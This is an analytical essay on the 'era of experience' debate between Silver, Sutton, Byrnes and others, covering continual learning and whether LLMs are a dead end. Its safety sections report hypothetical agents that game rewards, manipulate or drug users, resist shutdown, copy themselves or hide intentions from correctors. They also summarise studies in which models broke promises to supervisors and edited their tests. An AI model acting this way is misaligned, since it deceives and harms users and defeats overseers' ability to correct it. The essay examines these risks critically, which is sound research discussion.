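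Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in letting an agent's reward function change. If an agent is given the goal of making paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and they concede that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. An agent that keeps learning can also adapt when hardware fails or society changes, and it may notice that it is upsetting people and stop. Real experiments, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. This delay also makes AlphaProof's success hard to repeat in a laboratory.

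Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene. Agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. People may also lose their jobs to automation.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will be made up of reinforcement-learning agents. He has worked for years on how to give such agents safe motives, and he says neither he nor anyone else has a plan that would work. He expects the two-level scheme to produce something like a human sociopath, an agent that cooperates for as long as cooperation serves its interests.

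Part of the problem is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored highly by spinning in circles while on fire. The fitness assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and stop her from switching the assistant off. An agent whose reward is a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. An agent whose reward includes signs of human happiness can increase that reward by manipulating the humans.

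Byrnes's other worry is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that differs from its reward. This can happen even if the reward function is right, because an agent judges a plan by its value function, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. Temporal-difference learning corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward function.

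His clearest example is that many people refuse a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicts, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. They are protecting their present goals from their own reward system. Most of us approve of this in people, but if an AI agent did the same, a programmer who was relying on the reward system to control it would have lost control.

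Developers deal with both problems today by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, with ever more impressive and profitable agents. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate its programmers' intervention and get around it, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody can correct it. Earlier failures might serve as a warning, but he thinks developers would train away the visible signs and believe they had solved the problem.

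Byrnes expects the agent's goals to be hostile because he thinks indifference to people is the default. An agent can learn everything about what people want without caring about it, much as a hunter understands an animal. Most people care about others, and he attributes this to social drives in the brain's reward system that nobody yet knows how to reproduce. LLMs pick up much of the resulting behaviour by imitating human text, so he takes the apparent niceness of 2025's LLMs as some real evidence in their favour. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience would not pick up kindness that way.

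He thinks the two-level scheme does not answer the objection because every reward function it can choose is unsafe. He calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the fitness example, if the user's tracker registers 100,000 steps on a paint shaker while she sleeps eight hours, the agent earns 104 points before her feedback and 124 after it. Setting the weight on steps to zero would remove the incentive to fake them, but the agent could still drug her to make her sleep. If the user's feedback is the final goal, the agent can gain by forcing or manipulating her into giving good feedback.

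He says rewarding only short-term results might help but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton promise. He thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it.

### Can trial and error keep up?

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as making paperclips began to distress people, though he did not claim to have the answers. Both sides accept that correction works on today's agents. They disagree about whether it will still work on an agent that understands its correctors, and Silver and Sutton do not explain why such an agent would report its mistakes honestly. Continual learning also makes safety harder to check, because an agent's weights may change within days of passing a test.

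Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer some evidence on how training by reward affects a model's motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3, an LLM, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor that it would not use that tool.

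| Share of trials in which the model broke its promise | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same was true in a test about falsifying reports. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers on harmless matters of coding style, but their preferences between other authorities changed little.

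Grounding the reward in consequences does not seem to prevent this. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had rewarded another model, gpt-oss-120b, for code that passed its tests, a measured result that needs no human rater. The model learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted this model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

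These results support Byrnes on an important point. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is grading it, the user's feedback in the two-level scheme may teach it what to show the user. But the results also fit part of Silver and Sutton's case, since the late version became much more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues did not find a model resisting correction to protect a goal of its own, which is what Byrnes's catastrophe requires. Their evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. It also comes from LLMs, which have read about graders, whereas an agent trained without human text would have to discover them for itself.

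Byrnes himself was too hopeful about the near term. In the comments on his post, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would probably fix very soon without new ideas. But Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. This finding weakens Silver and Sutton's argument more than his, because it concerns the stage at which both sides expected trial and error to work.

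### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and has since hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms.

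The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin say it will do this without pre-training. This goes further than the essay, and further than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. Omitting pre-training would also remove the human text that Byrnes credits for the better behaviour of LLMs.

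Silver responds to the safety question by saying that his agents will learn in simulations, where researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this," he said in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). One advantage is that an agent that mistreats others in a simulation harms nobody. But researchers couldn't tell from watching whether an agent was kind only because kindness earned reward there. The plan also relies on simulated worlds far more than Sutton would like, as he calls any simulation of the world microscopic.

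### Succession

Sutton is less worried than Byrnes about AI systems that people do not control. In a September 2025 speech, he called fear of AI "exaggerated" and said that certain people and organisations stoke it for their own benefit, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In an earlier talk, he had asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that the essay is also about AIs that don't exist yet, and that Sutton is willing to reason about their abilities.

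Sutton told Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued in four steps that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide for it how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted the four steps but replied that they do not make every successor acceptable. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them. None of the four steps concerns what the successors will want, so even if Sutton is right about all of them, it still matters whether someone can answer Byrnes before succession happens.

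## The claim that large language models are a dead end, and the replies

In September 2025 Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Sutton under a title saying that Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end. "Dead end" is Patel's summary. Sutton said that LLM developers were "starting in the wrong place", and that he expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and eventually replace LLMs. His argument has four premises: LLMs have no goal, they stop learning once people start using them, animals do not learn by imitation, and methods built on human knowledge have always done worse than methods that scale.

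### Goals and ground truth

An LLM learns what a person would say, and Sutton thinks this is different from learning what will happen. Suppose an LLM has learned to give plumbing advice from text written by people. If following its advice floods a kitchen, the training text stays the same. Sutton argued to Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say. For the same reason, he rejects the common view that human text gives a model a useful prior, meaning a first guess that later experience can improve. He thinks a guess has to be about something that can turn out true or false, and that an LLM has nothing like that to guess about.

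Patel replied that LLMs do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answered that this doesn't count, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Eight days later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are closer than Sutton allows. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was.

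But imitating text differs from learning from reward in two ways. The training text continues in the same way whatever the model guesses, so the model never sees a consequence of its own action. The text also supplies the right answer, whereas a reward shows only how good the guess was. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, the right answer can carry up to log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information, while a reward that marks the guess right or wrong carries at most one. So imitation gives the model far more information at each step, but that information is about the text rather than the effects of the model's actions.

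Sutton's description of that text is a little too narrow. The text includes weather logs, laboratory results and the output of computer programs, and a model that predicts the next entry in a weather log is predicting the weather. Sutton would still deny that an LLM has a transition model. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, reported by Hu Hanyan (2026), he said that a transition model should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" An LLM will answer that question, but Sutton objects that it will not be surprised or change if the answer proves wrong. That objection is about the lack of learning after release.

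A better reply is that after training LLMs to predict text, developers now train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. By the time of the interview, an LLM had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel said that this model seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right, and asked why developers couldn't extend the approach to other fields. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is like planning with known rules, while "the empirical world has to be learned".

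In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof shows that a system first trained on human text can help discover something no human knew. This result doesn't count against Sutton's distinction, because he had already named Lean as a case where the rules are known.

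Software is harder for Sutton to dismiss. The rules of a programming language are known, but an agent working on a company's software has to find out what the existing code does and why it fails. Silver and Sutton's own essay treated running code and observing the result as a step towards learning from experience. Office work on a computer has even fewer fixed rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

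The premise that LLMs have no goal therefore applies to their first stage of training, not to the finished products of 2026. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called the claim absurd. He described Sutton's position as a form of essentialism, in which LLMs can never do one thing because they lack another, no matter what they turn out to do.

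Sutton is still right that people choose the goals. Patel made this point for him in the follow-up, calling the training tasks "human furnished playgrounds". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if developers were close to building a system that learns like a human.

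### Learning after release

Sutton thinks the dream behind LLMs is to teach a system everything in advance, so that it never has to learn anything on the job. He considers this impossible in a big world.

Patel replied that models can learn in context, while their weights stay fixed. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem often writes out one approach, drops it if it isn't working and tries another. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that he thought Sutton had not fully responded to this. He pointed out that developers also give models files of notes that carry over from one session to the next, so a model can learn by writing text as well as through changes to its weights.

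In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel and Karpathy compared how much a model keeps from its training data and from its current input. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the version with 70 billion weights can hold about 0.07 bits for each of them. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its current input, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the current input to working memory.

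Memory use is one reason in-context learning can't simply replace changing the weights. At the same 320 kilobytes a token, an employee's working day of 50,000 tokens would take up 16 gigabytes, and a year of 250 such days would take up 4 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, and a model can summarise its notes, but summarising means deciding what to leave out, and the model can use its notes only as well as its fixed weights allow.

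In-context learning has nevertheless become much stronger since the interview. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its overall score was 99.9%. According to the software company MindStudio, the test setup preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and the ARC Prize team warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

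This result is a problem for Sutton's claim that LLMs will "not make any changes" in response to what happens. Nobody gave Astra the rules of these games, so it can't have been planning with known rules either. But the games are tiny compared with a workplace, and a player can finish one before it runs out of room for notes. The result shows that a system with fixed weights can learn a small, new environment, but not whether it could keep learning a large one for years.

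Sutton's statements also differ on whether this counts as learning. He counted it in his 2025 essay with Silver, but when Sonya Huang mentioned memories and in-context learning to him in 2026, he answered only that "their weights never change". Javed gave a more careful answer in the same Sequoia Capital interview. He accepted that an agent can keep some of what it learns in its current state, but said it must also be able to update its weights. Javed's position is easier to defend. As the example of tracking a changing number showed, memory can do some of what learning does, and the dispute is about how much.

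Huang's next example was a product whose weights do change. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In a 2025 account of its training, the company gave a simplified example in which the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, a suggestion earns on average

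0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to speak up only when p is above 25%. Cursor collects these responses from its users and releases retrained versions, sometimes several in a day. It reported that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. The reward here comes from what a user does with the suggestion, so the example also counts against the premise that LLMs have no goal.

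Javed agreed that Cursor's models are examples of continual learning, but called the method very inefficient. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to "fight with 100,000 other people". If she dislikes a kind of suggestion that most programmers accept, the update will still favour it, unless something in her files leads the model to treat her differently. Cursor can't train on her responses alone, because the model would forget too much of what it knows.

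Sutton told Patel that he would want copies of an agent to pool what they learn. But he worried that an agent could "lose [its] mind" if it took in another's knowledge and that knowledge changed how it thought. He and Javed want each copy to learn from its own life first.

Patel proposed letting an LLM decide when to train itself. It would call a training program as it now calls a calculator, and reinforcement learning would reward it for teaching itself well. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had already tried something close to this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, and reinforcement learning favoured notes that led to correct answers later. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without the passage in front of it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages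 in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is why Sutton and Javed think the field needs new learning algorithms and not just more frequent training.

### Do animals learn by imitation?

When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied "No, of course not" and asked about the first six months of life. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them how. He said that psychologists count prediction and trial and error among the basic processes of animal learning, but "nothing like imitation".

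For decades, the best evidence against Sutton's view of imitation was that newborn babies seemed to stick out their tongues after an adult did. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested this on 106 babies, four times each between the ages of one and nine weeks. The babies were just as likely to stick out their tongues when an adult did something else. Andrew Meltzoff, who had first reported the effect, and other researchers reanalysed the data and argued that it did show some imitation. Newborn imitation is therefore at best weak and hard to find, which supports Sutton.

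Songbirds make his claim look too broad. A young zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually its father, and then practises for weeks until its own song matches. This is plainly a kind of imitation, but the adult supplies only the sound. The young bird has to discover which movements of its throat and breath produce that sound, and it has to hear itself to do so. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi deafened young white-crowned sparrows that had heard the adult song but had not yet practised it, and they never sang it properly.

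The practice resembles temporal-difference learning. Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played a distorting noise over certain syllables while zebra finches sang, so that the birds heard themselves make mistakes. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an often-distorted syllable came out clean, so their firing signalled whether the song had gone better or worse than expected. The bird learns by trial and error to match the song it is copying.

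Sutton and Javed make the same point about people. A child can hear somebody say "Paris", but nobody can tell her how to move her tongue. Javed added that copying Sutton's exact mouth movements would produce a different sound, because their mouths are shaped differently. Karpathy agrees that animals, unlike LLMs, do not learn from examples of the right action. The nearest thing he could think of was a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon, and he doubted that the child's brain treats even that as training.

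Copying matters much more in human culture. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people survive in places like the Arctic by copying skills that no individual could work out. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc to remove its cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide can cause serious illness years later. A woman who tried skipping the other steps would save a lot of work and see no harm, so trial and error would lead her to adopt a method that slowly poisoned her family.

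This is a harder case than the founder who waits ten years for money, because the founder gets reliable signs of progress along the way. Sutton said he thought about Henrich's theory "the same way" as Patel, but called cultural learning a small thing on top of trial and error. He added that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon.

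Even if Sutton is right about animals, it is unclear why this should count against LLMs. Animals can't observe the muscle movements of others, so they can't learn from examples of the right ones. An LLM's actions are words, and people have written trillions of them. The argument is stronger for robots, which have to move, though engineers can steer a robot by hand and record the correct movements.

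### Starting from human knowledge

Sutton accepts that a system could in principle start from human knowledge, but he told Patel that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He admitted he was speculating about the reason. By 2026 he was describing LLMs as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation but the limited supply of human text would eventually hold them back.

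Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, borrowing the analogy from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone directly from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He made the same argument about Go. AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, was better than AlphaGo, which began with human games. But AlphaGo was already superhuman, and AlphaZero used much more computation. On this evidence, human data can be the quickest way to a first success even if it is unnecessary in the long run.

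Learning from scratch is also much harder outside board games. A network that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10²⁵⁰ of producing a particular 50-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI in the 2010s, when he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent rarely got a reward, so it did not learn. He says today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on top of an LLM.

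Karpathy doubts that animals learn from scratch, though they seem to. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has prepared its brain. Nobody can rerun evolution, so Karpathy treats training on internet text as a substitute and calls it "our crappy evolution". Patel, defending Sutton's position, replied that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore mostly supply a way of learning, whereas training on text supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that training on text supplies both, and that the knowledge may even get in the way. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

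He also conceded to Sutton that LLMs are not a pure case of the bitter lesson, because people write the training text, select the examples and tune the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. But he doubted that a pure case exists outside simple closed worlds like Go.

The history Sutton cites is therefore weaker support than it looks for the claim that LLMs are a dead end. It concerns researchers who neglected learning because they were attached to human knowledge, whereas LLM developers have moved a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning. According to Jin Yezi (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Sutton himself told reporters in July 2026 that eight years of reliance on human data had disappointed him, but that agents were bringing the field back to learning from experience.

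His own statements also seem inconsistent. In his essay with Silver, he called today's technology a strong enough foundation, but five months later he told Patel that LLMs were the wrong place to start. The two claims are compatible if the foundation means neural networks and computing power in general, but the essay's main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. In 2026, Javed took a milder position than Sutton had with Patel. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he said, and his only big disagreement was with developers not letting the model learn afterwards.

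Patel expects LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors along the lines Sutton describes. There are early signs of the first step. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considered GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. If Patel is right, Sutton could be right about what the best systems will look like but mistaken that LLMs were the wrong place to start.

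### A quarter of intelligence?

In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he had not expected from neural networks. He was frustrated that people treat language use as all of intelligence, when he thinks it is "like 20 percent or a quarter". He expects LLMs to succeed for a while but said they might be at risk once agents like Oak exist.

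He did not say how he arrived at a quarter, and the figure is hard to reconcile with what LLMs could do by the end of the year. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He excluded physical work and dealing with other people, which Sutton would count as most of intelligence. He also found that the model was still far behind people in parts of many tasks, although its weaknesses were no longer simple errors and had become harder to describe.

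To look for such weaknesses, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

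This is weak support for Sutton's premise about learning after release. Epoch's employees have had months to learn what their colleagues consider a good chart, but settling for a first attempt is a failure of judgement that even a system that never stopped learning could have. Epoch also tested only single tasks. To isolate the effect of continual learning, someone would have to keep a model and a new employee in the same job for several months and compare how much each improved.

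The rise from 65% to 82% came from Anthropic's release of a new model and didn't require any model to learn on the job at Epoch. As long as developers can replace their models this quickly, users will see steady improvement at common tasks even if the models' weights never change in use. But each new model will still start with no information about a particular firm beyond what somebody has written down for it.
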